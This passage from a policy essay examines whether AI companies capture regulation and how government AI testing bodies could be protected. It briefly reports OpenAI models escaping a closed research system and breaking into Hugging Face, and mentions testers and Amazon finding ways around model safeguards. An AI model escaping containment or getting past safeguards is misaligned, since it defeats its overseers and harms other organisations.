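Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are more exposed to regulation than small companies in general. Once a company of any size releases a model's parameters, it can no longer withdraw the model or block a dangerous user, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. A rule requiring this control would therefore amount to a ban on open-weight models. Amodei has argued that the loss of control makes these models harder to keep safe, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic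 unite against open models* reports. Supporters value them because no single company can decide who uses them, and because researchers can modify and study them more freely.

In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and that Anthropic, which has never released such a model, did not sign. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks. OpenAI, which has released one, says that they help widen access to AI and that Chinese progress with them is no argument against openness. It wants a national framework to cover them but has not explained how that would work. Regulation therefore seems most likely to burden rivals when it covers open-weight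 models, though how much depends on rules that nobody has written yet.

### Why do they ask?

Frontier developers could profit from entry barriers, but that is weak evidence of motive, for the reason Noll gave about searching for winners. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues offered several other explanations. One thought that some companies sincerely wanted to protect public safety, and another thought that they wanted stable rules. A former congressional staffer suspected that large companies wanted the law to require what they already did, so that competitors would have to match their practices while they avoided new costs themselves. This last motive is close to that of the bootleggers in Yandle's theory.

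Since then, it has become more plausible that AI companies want predictable rules. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised controls worse than anything President Biden had proposed. A company that expects the government to intervene anyway may prefer a written procedure, even an expensive one.

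The specific rules a company supports are better evidence of its motives than its general statements. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and allowed the state attorney general to sue companies that violated it. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. The bill Anthropic endorsed would have exposed it to costs and lawsuits, which is evidence against the idea that it only wants rules it can meet at no cost. Anthropic may still have hoped that the bill would hurt other companies more.

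Requests for a slowdown are more ambiguous. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition stating that no company could afford to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by defecting although both would gain from cooperating. If every developer slowed down, all might be safer, but one that slowed down alone would lose business. This is a reasonable explanation of why a company would ask the government to restrain it. But the members of a cartel also want someone to enforce their agreement, because they all profit from restricting output while each is tempted to cheat.

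Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from making such agreements. Anthropic has said, in a statement quoted in Lawfare, that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages cooperation on safety. A House bill introduced on 23 July 2026 would settle how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors.

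The pleas became more urgent in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called "racing forward at all costs" absurd, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) answered that the companies should stop pretending they needed a suspension of antitrust law to form a cartel. On 2 December, the Axios journalists Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were again "begging" for limits because they did not trust themselves or each other in an unregulated race. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted them and added that perhaps the companies just wanted to secure their position and block newcomers.

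The cartel objection has little force against a law that covers only the sharing of warnings about dangerous models, because sharing a warning restricts nobody's output. It has more force against an agreed pause, especially one that also binds companies behind the leaders, since the leaders would then keep their advantage. A pause that bound only the leaders would let everyone else catch up, which no cartel would want.

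### Would the public lose?

Even rules that favour large companies can be worth having. Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. Large chains probably comply more easily than small owners, but customers are still better off with the rules. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this would be weak capture at most. In response to the warning about China, Kahn says China already has stricter laws than the United States on data labelling and identifying AI-generated content.

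Sacks's deeper objection, which doesn't apply to restaurant licences, is that AI is too powerful to centralise. If a few approved companies ended up controlling a technology of such economic and military importance, the harm could go well beyond higher prices. But the models themselves also pose a danger. Kahn reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed research system and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then suspended parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest runs on hold for longer. The incident makes it hard to dismiss the safety case as a pretext, but it doesn't show which rules would reduce the danger without restricting competition too much.

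Present evidence does not prove that AI companies are using regulation to keep out competitors. The companies did ask for rules, and some versions of those rules would hurt rivals, especially developers of open-weight models. There is much weaker evidence that the companies intended to protect themselves or that the rules would harm the public. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations from companies that would themselves profit from lighter rules. They also cite research on Boston, where talk of capture helped to justify deregulating ride-hailing.

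### The case for corrosive capture

Many researchers worry more about corrosive capture, the weakening or blocking of rules. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts, mostly American, in January and February 2024. They showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. For example, companies did this by warning that regulation would mean losing a race with China, or by promoting their own voluntary safety policies as a template for the law. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews and influence through academic research in 10.

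Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed using AI policy to limit competition. One of them thought that companies weren't yet seeking barriers to competition because they hadn't turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds, given Anthropic's revenue since then. Most of the experts did not believe that American AI policy had already been captured.

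Interviews like these can reveal private meetings and informal pressure that leave no public record, but they cannot establish what companies intended or whether a policy would have been different without the companies' involvement. The sample was not random and included nobody then employed by a developer of general-purpose models. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they had no common standard for judging when policy had departed from the public interest.

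In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to "hyping technologies", and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels.

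The count depends heavily on which articles the researchers read. Twenty-five came from their own collection of stories about capture, and 40 percent of these mentioned lobbying. The other 75 were Reuters stories from a systematic search around AI summits and the negotiation of the EU's AI Act, and only 3 percent of these mentioned lobbying. Some of the mechanisms are also not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. A company that ignores copyright law breaks a rule, but it redirects regulation only if it also persuades the authorities to tolerate the violation. Birhane and colleagues say their results cannot show whether any of the tactics changed a regulation. The study is more useful as a list of tactics to investigate than as a measure of how much capture occurs.

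Individual cases give better evidence of intent. Wei and colleagues describe how Cédric O, a former French official who had joined the AI company Mistral, lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who opposed what it considered misguided technology regulation. Birhane and colleagues report later pledges of tens of millions of dollars from the firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to promote "industry-friendly policies". These donors want lighter rules, but their spending doesn't establish that they have succeeded or that the public has been harmed.

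Total lobbying figures are weaker evidence, because a company can lobby for stricter rules as well as against them. Industry hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported record lobbying spending in the first quarter of 2026, $1.6 million in Anthropic's case, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. But the two companies disagreed about how strict the Massachusetts bill should be. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

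The largest current test is federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. The Trump administration made overturning state AI laws a priority, but Axios judged this a distant goal unless Congress or federal agencies acted. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* describes a bipartisan proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan to set national rules reflecting some of the standards in California, Illinois and New York. Semafor expected the proposal to match some of Altman's goals.

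A company may want preemption simply because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty. The public would lose little if Congress replaced the state laws with equally strict federal standards. But if Congress cancelled them without a comparable replacement, the result would resemble the federal rulings that exempted banks from state mortgage laws before the financial crisis.

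## Could the government bodies that test AI be captured, and what would protect them?

Britain and the United States have each set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and began work in November 2023. Its researchers test whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and look for ways around the companies' safeguards.

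The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, it tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and compares American models with foreign ones. It is also the industry's main point of contact in the government, and is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

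Both institutes lack the powers of a regulator. They cannot make a company hand over a model, order it to fix a fault, stop a release, grant licences or set prices. But a company could still gain from a flattering report or from an institute's silence about a dangerous flaw.

Capture of CAISI would be hard to identify, because if it is friendly to AI companies, it may only be doing what the government asked. Carpenter suggested comparing an agency's conduct with its statute, but CAISI still lacked formal authorisation from Congress in September 2025, when the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, was urging Congress to grant it (Beard 2025, *National security think tank advocates for legislation to support research*). The nearest substitute is NIST's list of duties, which includes helping the industry as well as testing its products. The Minerals Management Service had a similarly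 mixed task.

### Dependence and distortion

The institutes depend on AI companies for access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers have since agreed to, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the early agreements did not provide for public reports. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading companies had still not given Britain's institute early access, despite promises at a summit five months before. In 2026, the American agency that defends critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release, according to IFP, a think tank that supports a larger role for CAISI.

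A company that can refuse testers access to its models can influence them without bribes. If testers expect to lose access to the next model after a harsh report, they have a reason to soften the report.

The testing bodies are also short of money and expertise. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If a specialist cost $250,000 a year, this would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Private companies pay much more than governments. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel argues that understaffed regulators come to rely on the firms they oversee for people and information. A firm can then overwhelm them with technical material, or share only the evidence that suits it. Even a well-staffed institute needs the company to explain how a model's safeguards work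 and to say whether the version being tested is the one it will sell.

Staff move in both directions between AI companies and the government bodies that test their models. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Like the SEC's trial lawyers, and unlike patent examiners, AI testers can impress future employers by being tough, which for them means finding serious flaws. But this is only an analogy, and companies might also prefer to hire people who were easy to work with.

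This is good evidence of dependence, but it doesn't show that any company has distorted a finding. Critics told the Associated Press that CAISI's findings could be altered or muted to please the industry, though they did not identify any that had been. In December 2025, the British institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, a result the companies would not have chosen. However, outsiders would find it much harder to notice a report that had been softened or abandoned.

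### The American arrangement of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos had advanced hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies in charge only have to consult NIST. The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, and Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without an existing law or a new one from Congress.

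Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a secret letter ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and another new model, Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. The department relied on export-control rules, which can treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner as an export. But someone who sends a question to a model never sees its parameters or code, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether this is a release. One provision the department cited concerned military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. A legal technology company sued on 23 June.

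On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government approved a wider launch in July. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both got their restrictions lifted within weeks through informal negotiations. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary only in name, since the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

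The administration finished its framework for voluntary testing in August but had still not published it a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). After the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued, the government released 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The government later refused to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

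The White House also tightened its control of CAISI. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials to let CAISI keep publishing its test results where possible, after reports that it had been ordered to stop (*CAISI Letter*, Senator Budd's office, 2026). NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the halt was not total. Publishing only findings about Chinese models would benefit American companies, but one assessment does not establish a pattern.

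CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. There, the three would report to the two officials Budd had written to. The commerce secretary had already invited those two to help manage CAISI. Some people think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and prominence.

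### Industry capture or political control?

There is some evidence that the industry influenced the executive order. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft from May gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some industry officials pushed for 14. The signed order allowed 30, which was most of the reduction they wanted. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) also describes reports that the administration edited the order to respond to industry concerns.

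But nobody has shown how many days the public interest required. A shorter period gives the government less time to find dangerous abilities, but it also lets trusted partners have the model sooner. A power company, for example, could use it to find weaknesses in its own systems before criminals do.

The Commerce Department's order is hard to explain as capture by the industry, because it took two new products away from Anthropic, a leading developer. A rival could in theory have arranged this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the order apparently followed a report from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards. But Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a lot to lose from the order. Transformer considered the decision arbitrary and could not easily tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to crush a company it disliked.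 The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February.

Political control fits more of these events than industry capture does. It is not necessarily bad, since elected leaders are supposed to direct agencies, and even the Center for American Progress accepts that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Control would become capture if a company or another private group repeatedly used its influence over the White House to redirect the testing for its own benefit. The Center imagines a president blocking one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. This example is hypothetical, but because the framework is secret, outsiders would struggle to find out if it happened.

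### Did a philanthropy capture AI policy?

Another accusation concerns Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has been one of the largest funders of work on catastrophic risks from AI. In October 2023, Politico reported that its money was paying the salaries of fellows working on AI policy in Congress and in federal departments, including Defense and Homeland Security. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit funded by Open Philanthropy, had placed the fellows. Two months later, Politico reported that the research organisation RAND had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year.

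Critics said that this network drew attention from existing harms, such as discrimination by algorithms, to speculative disasters. They also suspected that the resulting rules would help the leading AI companies, with which the funder had close ties. Open Philanthropy, then run by Holden Karnofsky, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and joined that company in 2025. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

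Carpenter and Moss's formal definition of capture mentions only the regulated industry, but elsewhere they write about the influence of "special interests" in general, which could include a charity or a campaign group. The same standard of proof can therefore apply to claims of capture by these groups.

Open Philanthropy spent money to get officials to take catastrophic risks seriously. Horizon replied that it did not tell fellows what policies to support, and that they worked for the offices that hosted them. Such fellowships are common. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since the 1970s, and Politico found that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google helped fund the association's AI fellows in 2023. This does not show that Horizon's arrangement was harmless. If a funder can influence an office by paying its staff, those companies had the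 same opportunity as Open Philanthropy.

The evidence that the funder redirected policy is weaker. Biden's order did reflect some of the funder's concerns, but Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, and the Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift since then from AI safety to security. It is also unclear whether the public lost anything, because the order's reporting requirements fell on the leading developers, who were training the largest models. And the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as a distraction. The conflicts of interest are real and justify disclosure, but they don't prove capture.

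### Matching the remedy to the problem

If congressional offices and agencies could afford their own AI experts, they would rely less on fellows paid by others. Wei and colleagues recommended building expertise in government and finding independent sources of funding. Moss and Carpenter report that contributors to their book gave similar advice. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar found that three public-health agencies with their own scientific expertise were more independent of industry than the bureau that regulates gun dealers. Nolan McCarty proposed giving specialists careers that do not depend on the regulated industry.

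The Center for a New American Security wants Congress to give CAISI stable, long-term funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger version with more capacity to test for catastrophic risks. Extra staff would not solve the problem of access, because developers would still not have to submit their models unless Congress required it.

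Industry funding would be quicker to arrange, but it could replace one kind of dependence with another. Von Knebel points to the Food and Drug Administration, where company fees pay for much of the cost of drug reviews. Approvals have become faster, but more drugs have come off the market for safety reasons, although this correlation doesn't prove that the fees were to blame. The industry-funded watchdog that Hassabis proposed would raise the same concern. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA, on which it would be modelled, relies on the SEC and on laws passed by Congress, so they want a new expert agency for AI. Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, who may be reluctant to offend the companies that pay them. California is addressing this problem by having the state designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks.

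The usual remedy for the revolving door is a cooling-off period, which bars officials from joining a company they oversaw for a set time after they leave government. It could make hiring even harder. Suppose an engineer could earn $500,000 at an AI company but takes a government job at $150,000. Two years of public service cost the engineer $700,000 in lost pay. If a one-year ban then forces the engineer into another $150,000 job, the loss rises to $1,050,000. A narrower rule could require testers to stop working on a company's models once they began talking to it about a job. This would cost them much less, but it wouldn't address officials who went easy on a company long before applying there.

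Rules about jobs don't help against cultural capture, because the officials sincerely share the industry's views. James Kwak suggested appointing "devil's advocates" inside agencies to argue against the prevailing view, and recruiting from more varied backgrounds. At an AI safety institute, one researcher might have to argue that a model is more dangerous than the draft report concludes. Outside advisers can help too, but only if the industry doesn't dominate them. Von Knebel describes an EU expert group on AI that had four ethicists among its 52 members and removed from its guidelines the "red lines" on autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens.

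Publication and public comment are remedies for hidden influence. When an American agency proposes a rule, it normally has to publish a draft and consider written comments from anyone. Companies might use their greater expertise to overwhelm officials with technical evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,664 comments about 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law. These findings give no reason to fear that inviting comments would in itself give the industry control of the process. However, the study measured what people submitted, not what changed officials' minds, and did not cover private meetings.

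People can't usefully comment on a framework they haven't seen. Testers have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as instructions for a working cyberattack, but they could still publish their methods and general conclusions. To limit political control, the Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but only if the government discloses the decision and the company can challenge it in court.

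The law professor Zephyr Teachout proposes a safeguard in case these protections fail. In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), she argues that AI companies want to replace ordinary law with a specialised regulator that they could control more easily. She would rather strengthen liability law, so that people harmed by AI could sue, and keep the powers of state attorneys general. A company that captured the federal regulator would then still face courts and state officials. Lawsuits over inadequate warnings, for example, forced drug makers to disclose risks that regulators had missed. Teachout also expects investors to avoid products that could bring huge damages.

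Liability would protect against capture better than against a catastrophe. A lawsuit for damages comes after the harm, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people. Investors may also ignore a liability larger than the company's value, because they can't lose more than they put in. Liability is therefore more useful alongside testing than in place of it. Congress could remove much of this protection by preempting state laws, depending on which ones it overrode.

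### One tester or several?

Teachout's proposal relies on dividing power, which economists have also recommended for regulators. In a 1999 paper that Moss and Carpenter quote, Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued that separate regulators each have less information and discretion, which makes it harder for an industry to collude with them.

The earlier numerical example of Laffont and Tirole's model shows why. A company that would gain $12 million from hiding a dangerous flaw could offer a single agency at most $8 million worth of favours. If two agencies have the evidence, the company must split the $8 million worth between them to silence both, so at least one will receive no more than $4 million worth. A reward slightly above $4 million, rather than $8 million, would then be enough to make that agency disclose the flaw.

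McCarty objects that even honest regulators of a complex industry may fail because they don't understand it. Dividing scarce experts among several agencies could leave each agency more dependent on the industry for information.

Which effect is larger depends on how much a team's ability falls when it is split. Suppose 20 specialists working together would find a flaw 80 percent of the time, while two separate teams of ten would each find it 40 percent of the time. If the two teams' chances are independent, at least one will find the flaw in 1 − 0.6² = 64 percent of cases. Suppose also that the company can silence the single team with probability *q* but can't silence the separate ones. The single team then reveals the flaw with probability 0.8(1 − *q*), which equals 64 percent when *q* is 0.2, so splitting the team is worthwhile only if the risk of collusion is greater than 20 percent.

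If each team of ten could find the flaw 60 percent of the time, at least one of the two would find it in 84 percent of cases, and two teams would be better even without collusion. But teams that rely on the same information from the company will tend to miss the same flaws, which makes a second team less valuable.

CAISI's small budget suggests that McCarty's problem is the more serious one in the United States now. The executive order already divides the work among the NSA, the Treasury and several other agencies, but they all answer to the president, so the division offers little protection against political control. The British institute would be a more independent check, if the secret framework allows companies to share their models with it. Congress could keep the testers together and require them to send their full results to its committees and to state regulators. No single official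 could then suppress a finding, although each additional recipient would make a leak of dangerous information more likely.
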